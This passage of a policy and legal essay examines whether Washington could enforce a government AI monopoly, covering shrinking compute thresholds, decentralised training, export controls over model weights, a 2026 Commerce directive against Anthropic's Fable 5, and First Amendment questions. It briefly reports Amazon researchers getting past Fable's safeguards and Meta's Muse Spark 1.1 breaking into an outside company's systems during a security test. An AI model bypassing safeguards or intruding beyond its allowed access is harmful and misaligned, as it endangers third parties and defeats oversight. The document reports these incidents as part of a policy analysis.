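| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 34 hours |

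If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer that could afford Inkling's training run would reach the capability in two years without spending more on computation. If it improves 1.8-fold a year, that would take almost four years.

The example assumes that the better methods reach outsiders. Many now do, because companies and universities publish them. Microsoft AI (2026), for instance, describes how Microsoft trained a trillion-parameter model from scratch and, by its own account, without distilling anyone else's model. Under a secretive monopoly, outsiders would depend on departing employees, research from abroad and their own discoveries, such as those behind Ai2's Olmo Hybrid. That model, from March 2026, reached the quality of Olmo 3 with 35% fewer training tokens, according to LabIndex, a directory of AI laboratories.

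The example also assumes that progress continues at a steady rate, that outsiders have good enough data, and that methods save as much in small training runs as in large ones. The savings may be lower in small runs, since some methods help most at large scale. But the calculation leaves out distillation and cheaper chips, both of which would make the capability easier to reach.

To stop private developers from training models with a given capability, the government would have to lower its compute threshold every year. If the compute needed for that capability fell by a factor of three each year, the threshold after three years would be 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, low enough to ban training another model like Inkling. If it fell by a factor of six, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the ban would apply to a non-profit trying to repeat Olmo 3. The project would then have to police universities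 and small companies as well as a few large laboratories. If the threshold rose with the frontier instead, there would be fewer developers to supervise, but private developers would eventually be allowed to train models with that capability.

### Would outsiders only ever publish yesterday's level?

Defenders of a monopoly can reply that the project would keep improving too, since it benefits from better methods as much as anyone and can also buy more chips each year. Suppose it starts at 10^26 FLOP and uses four times as much computation every year, while methods improve threefold a year for everyone. Its effective computation grows twelvefold a year, while that of an outsider that keeps repeating a run of Inkling's size grows only threefold. After two years the outsider has reached the project's starting point, but the project's lead has grown from a factor of 9 to 144.

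On these assumptions the outsider also falls further behind in time. It needs two years to match the project's starting level and a little over four to match the level the project reaches after one year. A monopoly could therefore keep the United States ahead of its rivals even if outsiders published older capabilities every few months. This is less reassuring to someone worried about a particular capability, because the public would still have it after two years, whatever the project had achieved by then.

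So far the gap has not widened in this way. The Manhattan Institute reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found the best open Chinese models to be four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in 2025. Developers of open models have also been spending more each year, and some have used distillation. A monopoly would make distillation harder and could deprive American start-ups of chips, so it might well widen the gap. But Mistral and the Chinese companies could keep raising their budgets.

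### Training across many sites

A government that wanted to enforce a threshold would mostly watch large data centres, which are easy to spot because they need so much power and so many chips. Enforcement would be harder if developers could spread a training run over many small sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of spreading out training. In distributed training, one organization coordinates several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many contributors supply their own computers and nobody is in central control. The paper's example of this is INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model with 10 billion parameters.

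A monopoly could easily police distributed training by a large company, because it would own or license the company. Decentralised training would be harder to police, but slow connections limit it. In ordinary training, the machines combine their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, this means sending about 20 gigabytes. A data centre can do that in about a second or less, while a fast home connection of one gigabit per second would take nearly three minutes.

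Low-communication methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. If the sites average every hundred steps instead of every step, they send a hundredth as much data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which large-scale training worked with connections about a hundred times slower than usual. It also cites start-ups that trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, but says it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.

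INTELLECT-1 was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. A run ten times as large would still be far below the 10^25 FLOP at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. But if training efficiency improved sixfold a year, after three years that run would be enough to produce the capability in the example above. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the run would have to be about 60 times as large as INTELLECT-1.

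Memory is another obstacle to training across many small sites. With common methods, each site has to hold a full copy of the model and the other values needed to train it. For a trillion parameters this takes roughly 16 terabytes, so even a small site would need dozens of data-centre GPUs. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes splitting training into pieces that consumer machines could handle separately. Its claim that networks of small actors could then train capable models depends on whether training can be split that well.

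Someone who wanted to evade supervision might do better to rent from several cloud companies and keep each part of the run below the reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. Regulators could respond by making cloud companies identify their customers and share records, but this would work only if foreign companies took part. According to the paper, limits on fast networking equipment probably would not help for long, and large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

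For now a monopoly could probably find any American training run near the frontier. Decentralised projects also tend to recruit contributors in public, so the authorities would often know about a run while it was under way. Stopping it would be harder if most of the contributors were abroad.

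## What powers Washington has to forbid a release

Suppose an American start-up has trained a model close to the frontier and wants to upload its weights to Hugging Face. It takes no government money and has never worked for the national project. If Congress had created a monopoly by statute, the start-up would already have broken the law by training the model. Without such a statute, officials would have to stop the upload with older laws that Congress wrote for weapons, factories and foreign trade. These laws could prevent only American releases, and most of them probably wouldn't prevent even those. The table describes the law as of late November 2026.

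| Power | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Does it reach the upload? | Would Congress have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Anyone who holds controlled American technology | A listing, or a letter from the Commerce Department | Probably not, because the rules exempt published material | Perhaps not: Commerce could narrow the exemption |
| Defense Production Act | Companies whose products the government needs for defence | A government order | No, except on a strained reading | Yes |
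| Emergency economic powers | People and companies under US jurisdiction | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Probably not, because of an exemption for information | Yes, to narrow the exemption |
| Invention secrecy orders | Inventors who apply for patents | A patent application that worries a defence agency | No, unless the start-up seeks a patent | Yes |
| Atomic Energy Act | Anyone, including private inventors | Information about nuclear weapons or materials | Only if the weights contain such information | Yes, to extend it to AI |

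### Publication under the export rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need a licence before they go abroad. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, treat sending a file abroad over the internet much like shipping goods. They also cover "deemed exports". If a company in California gives controlled technology to an Indian engineer who is not a permanent US resident, the rules treat this as an export to India.

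Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls model weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. If BIS had put the start-up's weights under export controls, the start-up would need a licence to email them to a customer in Paris.

But section 734.7 exempts published software and technology from the regulations entirely. Material generally counts as published once the public can get it and is free to pass it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. The start-up could therefore apparently post its weights for anyone in the world to download without a licence, even though it would need one to give them to a single French company. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that even Anthropic, which had only sold access to its model, had a plausible claim to the exemption.

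The start-up's release would presumably qualify under a permissive licence such as MIT's, but it might not if the licence stopped downloaders from sharing the file.

Officials might argue that the weights are still controlled at the moment of upload because nobody has published them yet. Under that reading the exemption would cover very little, since every paper and program is unpublished until someone publishes it. But wilful violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison, so a small company that had just received a warning letter from Commerce would probably wait for a court ruling before releasing the weights.

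Commerce could also change the exemption, which is in its own regulations. In 2020 it did so for files that let people make guns with 3D printers, so those files stay controlled even when someone posts them online. A similar clause could let Commerce restrict the uploading of weights for models trained with more than a set amount of computation, without a vote in Congress. The clause would probably face an immediate court challenge, because it is unclear whether weights are speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

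### Control number 4E091

BIS has already written one export control specifically for model weights, and the control did not cover open models. The bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of the debate over the rule was about chips, but it also created control number 4E091 for the weights of advanced closed models. The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning.

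Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination. BIS would have presumed approval for 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and France, and denial for everyone else, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained on certain American chips.

Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) lists three exemptions:

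- Published weights were exempt, whatever their size.
- A closed model built on published weights was exempt if the further training took no more than 10^25 operations, or 10% of the training operations if that was higher.
- A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than that of the most powerful published model.

Under the third exemption, if the start-up had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model trained with less would also have come off the control list. BIS presumably saw no point in controlling a model when a stronger one was free to download. But this meant that a publisher could raise the threshold for control by releasing a model trained with more compute than any earlier open model. This made little practical difference at the time, because BIS did not think any existing model met the criteria.

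The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) reports that BIS said the rule burdened industry, strained relations with countries it put in a second tier, and "stifled American innovation". But the announcement was only a press release and an instruction not to enforce the rule. *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* (National Law Review) reports that 4E091 was still in the regulations in July 2026, and that Commerce could start enforcing it without notice. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded that the non-enforcement announcement was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress.

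A new BIS rule from mid-November 2026 formally rescinds the old one, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It takes effect when it is published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gave 19 November as the expected date. The rescission changes little for the start-up, because the old rule's control on model weights, 4E091, never applied to published weights.

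### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to Fable 5 or the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied both in the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. US citizens and permanent residents were exempt, but Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

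The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Commerce imposed the restriction through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for something. BIS had used the same method in April 2025 to block sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that these letters don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence decisions involve.

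Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government. Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the method was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the company, this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the method could make a cyber weapon operational and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Kessler said the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks.

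The letter's legal basis was also odd. It cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but restricted all foreigners. It also relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process for such controls. They also asked whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained unrestricted, which would let foreigners get the abilities the policy was meant to keep from them.

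On 26 June Commerce let a group of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. In return, according to Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, but Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions.

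Commerce had thus gained some influence over Anthropic's later releases without a new law. Around the same time, according to the law firm Steptoe, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organizations that the White House had approved. OpenAI said it did not want this arrangement to become the long-term default.

A letter would be much less effective against open weights. Fable had been public for three days when Anthropic switched it off, and everyone lost access within hours. If Anthropic had published the weights, people would have had three days to copy them. To stop the start-up, Commerce would have to learn about the planned release and send its letter before the upload.

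### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The June letter restricted people who typed questions into a model on Anthropic's servers. Those users never received the weights, so it is unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything to them.

Under the regulations, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review argues that using a hosted model is not one. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. BIS had also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Rozenshtein thinks this is why the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology, which would hardly be necessary if existing law covered such use.

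Commerce could answer that access to a model amounts to release, because users can extract its abilities from its answers through distillation. The essay's reply is that the regulations exclude finished programs (object code) from deemed exports, even though a skilled foreign programmer could work backwards from one to something like its source code. If the rules allow that risk, they should presumably allow the risk of distillation too.

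Under another theory, the government could control a model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a controlled cyber weapon might count as technology even when a model wrote them. Rozenshtein finds this arguable but doubts it would justify a ban on all foreign use unless Anthropic's filters were failing. The June letter named the two models but did not identify any dangerous answers.

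The case against the letter looks stronger, at least for ordinary users. Commerce had a better argument for restricting Anthropic's foreign engineers, because some of them worked directly with the weights. But restricting them could also keep the government from getting the fixes it wanted. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading laboratories as high as 70%, though many of those people are presumably citizens or permanent residents.

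A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which removed much of the reason for a court to decide the point. The dispute matters a great deal to a company that sells access but much less to the start-up, which would be handing over the weights themselves and would argue in its defence that it had published them.

### Where export controls could act after publication

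In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work after that, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning things that users of the weights still need and cannot download.

Computing power is the obvious thing for Washington to control, and the November 2026 rule shows roughly how far such a control might go. The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world that use certain American chips. A centre's owner or supplier needs a licence to give a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo access to more than a set amount of computing power. According to National Law Review, the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses for chips. An Nvidia H100 rates just under 16,000,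 so the limit equals about 750 H100s.

A Chinese company could run into this limit if it tried to retrain the start-up's model on a large scale or serve it to millions of customers. Someone who only wanted to run the model would stay well under it, because sixteen H100s, about 2% of the allowance, have enough memory for a trillion parameters at one byte each. A control like this could slow a foreign rival's work on published weights, but it would do very little to stop a small group from using them in a cyberattack.

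Commerce could also control whatever the start-up had kept private, because the exemption covers only published material. A foreign customer could still need a licence to get the training code or an unreleased version. Such controls would make a published model somewhat harder to improve, but the public would still have it.

### Production, emergency and secrecy laws

The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and make companies put government orders first. In the February 2026 dispute, the Department of War threatened to use it to change Anthropic's terms of service. The department was therefore seeking more use of a model, not trying to keep one off the internet.

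When Anthropic did not give way, the government used its power as a customer. On 27 February a presidential directive told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the department designated it a supply chain risk under a procurement statute. A district court blocked parts of this on 26 March, according to National Law Review. If officials treated the start-up the same way, it would lose government business but could still upload its model. They might instead try to reserve the model for the government under the allocation power, but allocation is for dividing up scarce things, and publishing the model would not leave the Pentagon with less of it.

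The International Emergency Economic Powers Act may be more useful. Once the president has declared an emergency over a threat from abroad, it lets the government block many transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The existing emergency order on information technology mainly concerns foreign products coming into the country, so the president would probably need a new order to cover American weights going abroad.

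The main obstacle is the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using the act to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit over Fable argue that the model and its answers qualify. Published weights may have a stronger claim, because Harvard Law Review describes the exemption in the sanctions rules as covering materials that already exist. A finished file of weights exists before anyone downloads it, while a hosted model writes each answer only when a user asks for it. A court could still decide that weights are more like a machine than a book and so fall outside the exemption.

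Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency says that disclosure would harm national security. The order lasts for a year, and the government can renew it. This power usually begins with a patent application, and companies rarely need a patent on something they plan to give away, so the start-up can avoid an order by not filing.

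The Atomic Energy Act comes closest to what a monopoly would need. It restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of nuclear material from the moment the information exists, even if a private person worked it out alone. The government tried to enforce this against a magazine, *The Progressive*, in 1979. Ordinary classification is much narrower. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they could classify the national project's weights but not the start-up's.

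A general-purpose model is not nuclear information, although one trained on weapons designs might contain some. To restrict other models as soon as their training ends, Congress would have to write a new definition of restricted information. There is a precedent for combining this kind of secrecy with a monopoly: the first Atomic Energy Act, in 1946, also gave the government sole ownership of fissile material and the plants that made it. But the definition would be harder to write for AI, because officials can recognize a bomb design by its subject, while nobody can tell how dangerous a model is from its weights without testing it. Congress might have to use training computation as a substitute, but the threshold would need to fall every year.

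### Policy on open weights in late 2026

The administration has so far shown little interest in stopping the start-up. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release. A classified threshold determines which models the system covers, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, and the order disclaims any intention to license models. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that American open-weight models are exempt from these reviews, and that Chinese ones apparently are too. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and smaller technology companies.

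MacCarthy thinks the exclusion makes no sense. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that a separate business decision to release the weights should not exempt a company from testing. The objection is good, since a company can take a closed model offline if it fails a test after release, but cannot recall published weights.

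The reviews are also less voluntary for covered companies than they look. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the July hearing that his bureau could restrict the spread of a model whose developer did not cooperate. The start-up could reasonably assume this warning was not meant for it, but the same officials could change their minds in a day, as they did with Fable.

Anthropic objected to the June letter but still says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. Such a law could cover both open-weight and closed models.

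The narrower Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the argument about hosted models, but it would not stop anyone from uploading model weights, because people do not get published weights through remote access. WilmerHale still described it as a proposal on 18 November 2026. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

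## Whether model weights are protected speech

If Washington forbade the start-up's upload, the company would probably sue under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Its supporters would say that "code is speech", a slogan that programmers took from three court cases decided around 2000. The judges decided much less than that. One court withdrew its opinion, and another upheld an order against publishing the code. In February 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the idea that the First Amendment covers all code. No court seems to have ruled on model weights yet, and a ruling either way would mainly affect American releases.

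### The cases behind the slogan

Regional appeals courts, called circuits, decided all of these cases. A circuit's rulings bind only the lower federal courts in its own states.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He asked the State Department whether he could publish its source code (the version of a program that people write and read), a paper on the method, and instructions in English. Officials classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed an export licence for all of it. Bernstein sued and won. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (May 1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, upheld his victory by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher treated the licensing rules as a prior restraint, a government order or licensing rule that blocks expression before publication. Courts strongly presume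 that prior restraints are unconstitutional.

Fletcher objected to how much discretion the rules gave officials. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review their final decision. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. It made no difference to her that the rules covered only exports, because they treated posting code on the internet as an export and so limited what Bernstein could tell other Americans too. An export rule against uploading weights would also limit what Americans could share with each other.

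Her opinion has no legal force, however, even in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. In September 1999, a majority of the court's judges voted to rehear the case and withdrew her opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that the government then settled and let Bernstein post his code before the larger panel could rule. Other courts still cite the withdrawn opinion.

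In Junger v. Daley (2000), a law professor in Ohio challenged the same encryption rules because he wanted to post programs he had written to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. They thought a court should consider what the code does when deciding how strictly to review the rules, and they sent the case back without deciding whether these rules were valid. Junger still binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

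Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001) was about a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted its source code and its object code, the translation that a computer runs. The Second Circuit accepted that both versions can be speech when one programmer shares them with another. But it upheld an order against posting them, because the law applied to the program's ability to unlock discs, not to any ideas it expressed. The decision binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

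### The 2026 ruling on gun files

The most recent decision is the least favourable to the start-up. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including an untraceable plastic pistol. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The company sued, arguing that the First Amendment protects all computer code.

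In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), three Third Circuit judges accepted that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that it does not cover purely functional code "with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. The judges rejected Junger's comparison of code with music because nobody uses a score for a purely functional purpose, while a program can make a machine act. They also pointed out that laws against spreading ransomware do not automatically violate the programmer's freedom of speech.

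Defense Distributed also argued that its files were information, and that sharing information is speech. The judges responded by citing older cases in which courts treated aeronautical charts as tools, like a compass, even though the charts contain information. This reasoning could hurt the start-up's case, since a file of weights also contains a lot of information that people mostly use without reading.

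The judges dismissed the case because the company's complaint listed file types without explaining which ones the law restricted or what they communicated, and the company turned down a chance to add those details. They did not rule that gun files are unprotected. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the ruling improves technology companies' chances of getting protection, because the court accepted that some code qualifies. That is true for code that people read, but a developer of open-weight models now has to prove that its files communicate something, which Junger's reasoning would have let it assume.

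The Supreme Court may take up the question. In its August petition, Defense Distributed (2026) says the Third Circuit created a split with other appeals courts, and asks whether communicative code needs further signs of expressiveness before the First Amendment covers it. New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the Court then asked it to (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026), which usually means at least one justice is interested. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, and at the start of December the Court had not said whether it would hear the case.

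### Recent AI cases that leave weights open

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War produced a First Amendment ruling. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it, and cancelled its designation as a supply chain risk, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). She acknowledged that courts owe the government deference on national security, but checked its reasons against what officials had said and done at the time. She did not decide whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are speech, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* notes. The ruling would help the start-up if officials blocked the release because of the start-up's politics, but not if they did so because of what the model can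 do.

Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging a Minnesota law against AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. On 4 September, a trial judge refused to suspend the law but did not settle the constitutional question (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*). A federal appeals court has sided with xAI and put the law on hold (CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*). The case concerns what a service produces for its users, and it may end before anyone brings a case about model weights.

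### Does the First Amendment cover weights at all?

A judge hearing the start-up's case would have to decide whether the First Amendment covers weights and, if so, how strong a justification the government needs. The Third Circuit told judges to assess coverage by looking at the details of the code and its use. The table lists what each side could plausibly argue about weights under the court's headings.

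| What the judge would examine | The government's answer | The start-up's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature of the file | Numbers for a machine to multiply, closer to object code than to source code | The Second Circuit covered object code too |
| How people use it | Most downloaders simply run it | Researchers take it apart, compare it and retrain it |
| Who communicates with whom | A developer instructs a computer | One group of scientists shares its work with others |
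| Purpose | To carry out whatever task a user sets | To publish a scientific result and help people write |
| What it communicates | Nothing a person can read | The developer's choices about what the model should learn |

Rozenshtein argues for the government's side by comparing a short program that builds a toy model with the list of weights inside it. Anyone with basic knowledge of the programming language can follow the program, but even an expert cannot tell what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it by computer. A real model would be far harder to read, since a trillion weights printed at 5,000 to a page would fill 200 million pages. Because people share weights mainly for machines to run, Rozenshtein thinks they are clearly not speech.

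He also answers the objection that scientists learn from weights. He quotes the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that the best way to learn how a padlock works is to take one apart. If an object were speech because people can learn about it by studying it, every object would be speech.

*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare article by Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, extends the argument. It argues that an automated process, rather than a person, produces a model's weights, and that the model's answers are not messages from its developer. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing, and can name a favourite Beatle even if everyone at the company disagrees with the choice. Salib argues in a separate article that AI outputs are not protected speech because no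 protected speaker is communicating through them.

The three professors think a court would still rightly strike down a law that forbade AI systems to criticize the government. They see general-purpose models as tools for expression, like loudspeakers, which get some protection but less than speech itself.

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, makes the fullest case for the start-up in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He distinguishes an algorithm, which tells a computer what to do, from the data it works on, and he counts weights as data. In a language model, these data represent a huge body of human writing, which developers have chosen and weighted to give the model a certain picture of the world. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.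 The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis sees no principled reason for protection to disappear when a developer encodes such a collection in weights.

To the objection that people can't read model weights, he replies that nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either, and that the First Amendment protects music without words. He limits his argument to language models. He assumes that a protein-folding model would receive only the protection that scientific data generally receive.

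*Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank TechFreedom, relies on a right to information and a right to editorial control. The right to information would give users a claim of their own. The Supreme Court recognized something similar for foreign publications in 1965, when it struck down a law requiring Americans to ask the post office in writing for communist propaganda sent from abroad. In *AI and the First Amendment*, also from TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) adds the practical argument that treating AI output as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide what answers AI may give.

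Legal writers disagree about whether a model's weights or its algorithms have the stronger claim to First Amendment protection. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), Mark and Scher say the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Paradis would give weights more protection than algorithms, because he regards most algorithms as mere instructions.

The government seems to have the better argument about an ordinary release. A compact disc plays the recording its maker chose, while a model writes something different for each user, including text its developer would object to. Paradis admits that language models do not usually convey particular ideas, though he doubts that this matters under current law. The NetChoice comparison is weak for a similar reason, since a reader of a social media feed sees the posts that the company selected, but a model's user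 doesn't see the training texts.

Still, the start-up would have a reasonable chance, especially if it gave the court the details that Defense Distributed left out. It could show that other laboratories study its weights to learn how models store facts, and that it published them with a paper explaining the training. This evidence would probably help most in New York, where Corley binds the trial courts, and least in New Jersey or Pennsylvania. Users have a separate argument, which Rozenshtein partly accepts. A rule that stopped people from using a model at all might violate their rights, but most users can use one through a company's servers without having the weights. That reply would be weaker if the monopoly sold little to the public.

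### How strictly a court would review a ban

If the First Amendment does not cover weights, the government needs only a rational reason for its rule, and preventing terrorism would easily qualify. If it does, judges would probably apply one of two tests.

Judges apply intermediate scrutiny when a rule targets what something does and limits speech only as a side effect. The rule must further an important or substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it must restrict speech no more than that interest requires, though the government need not choose the least restrictive method available. Judges apply strict scrutiny when a rule targets speech because of its content. The rule must then be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, so the government usually loses if a less restrictive rule would work as well.

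Suppose Congress banned the publication of any model that could carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. The government would compare the ban to Corley, since the danger comes from what the software does. Intermediate scrutiny would then probably apply even if weights were speech. A ban on models that explain how to make a dangerous virus is harder to classify, because the harm occurs only if a person reads the model's answers and acts on them. The start-up could argue that Congress was banning the model for the content of those answers.

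The ban on cyberattack models would have a good chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein thought the same of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor later vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models to certify that a model lacked extremely hazardous abilities, or to take precautions that would probably have ruled out an open-weight release. They compare this to banning outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even if it temporarily prevents protesters from burning effigies. They say the bill would have been at risk of being struck down only if officials had abused it, for example by rejecting every safety certificate without reading it.

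A threshold based only on training computation would be harder to defend, because it would forbid large models that had passed every safety test and allow smaller ones that had failed. Officials can test a finished model, so the threshold's convenience before training is a weak reason to block the model's release.

Strict scrutiny would be much harder for the government to satisfy. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but the start-up could propose milder measures, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or giving defenders a few months to prepare. Officials would have to show that these would not be enough. Paradis notes that restrictions have sometimes survived strict scrutiny in national security cases. In 2010, for instance, the Supreme Court applied a demanding test to a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups and upheld the ban.

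Foreign open models would make a ban harder to defend under either test. In a cable television case that applied intermediate scrutiny, the Supreme Court said that a rule must relieve a real harm in a direct and material way. If anyone can download a Chinese model with the same dangerous ability as a banned American one, a judge may ask what the ban prevents. The government could answer that releasing another such model would still help some attackers, or that restricting American models still reduces risk because they are better. It would need evidence for either claim. A ban would therefore be easiest to defend in court if American models were well ahead of foreign open ones, or if China had stopped publishing its own.

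### Requiring a licence first

The law normally deals with harmful speech by punishing it afterwards, and developers who break a ban on releasing weights would risk the same. Punishment cannot bring back published weights, so the government has a good practical reason to require a licence before release. But courts distrust licensing more than any other way of restricting speech, because officials can suppress something by delaying a decision, and speakers may censor themselves to stay on good terms with the officials who issue licences.

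The government won a prior restraint against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979, mainly because of how much harm a mistake might do. The magazine planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on interviews and unclassified material, but the government said the article contained restricted nuclear information. Judge Robert Warren did not think the article would let an ordinary reader build a bomb, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner, and in March he blocked publication. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war.

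The order kept the article out of print for about six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled. *The Progressive* then printed the article. Warren's decision does not bind other courts, but it shows that a judge may stop a publication when the possible harm is enormous and irreversible.

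A government lawyer could use Warren's reasoning against a model that seemed able to help design a biological weapon. The comparison with secret bomb designs would be much less convincing for a model that was merely large. Warren also ruled on one article, while a general licensing scheme would delay every model above its threshold, including many that turned out to be harmless.

If weights are not speech, licensing them raises few First Amendment problems. Mark and Scher suggest copying existing systems, such as the approval of aircraft designs, the staged approval of medicines, or the rules for preventing accidents at nuclear plants. Some of these would probably be unconstitutional if applied to speech. Drug companies, for example, have to prove that a medicine is safe before they sell it, but no similar rule applies to newspaper articles.

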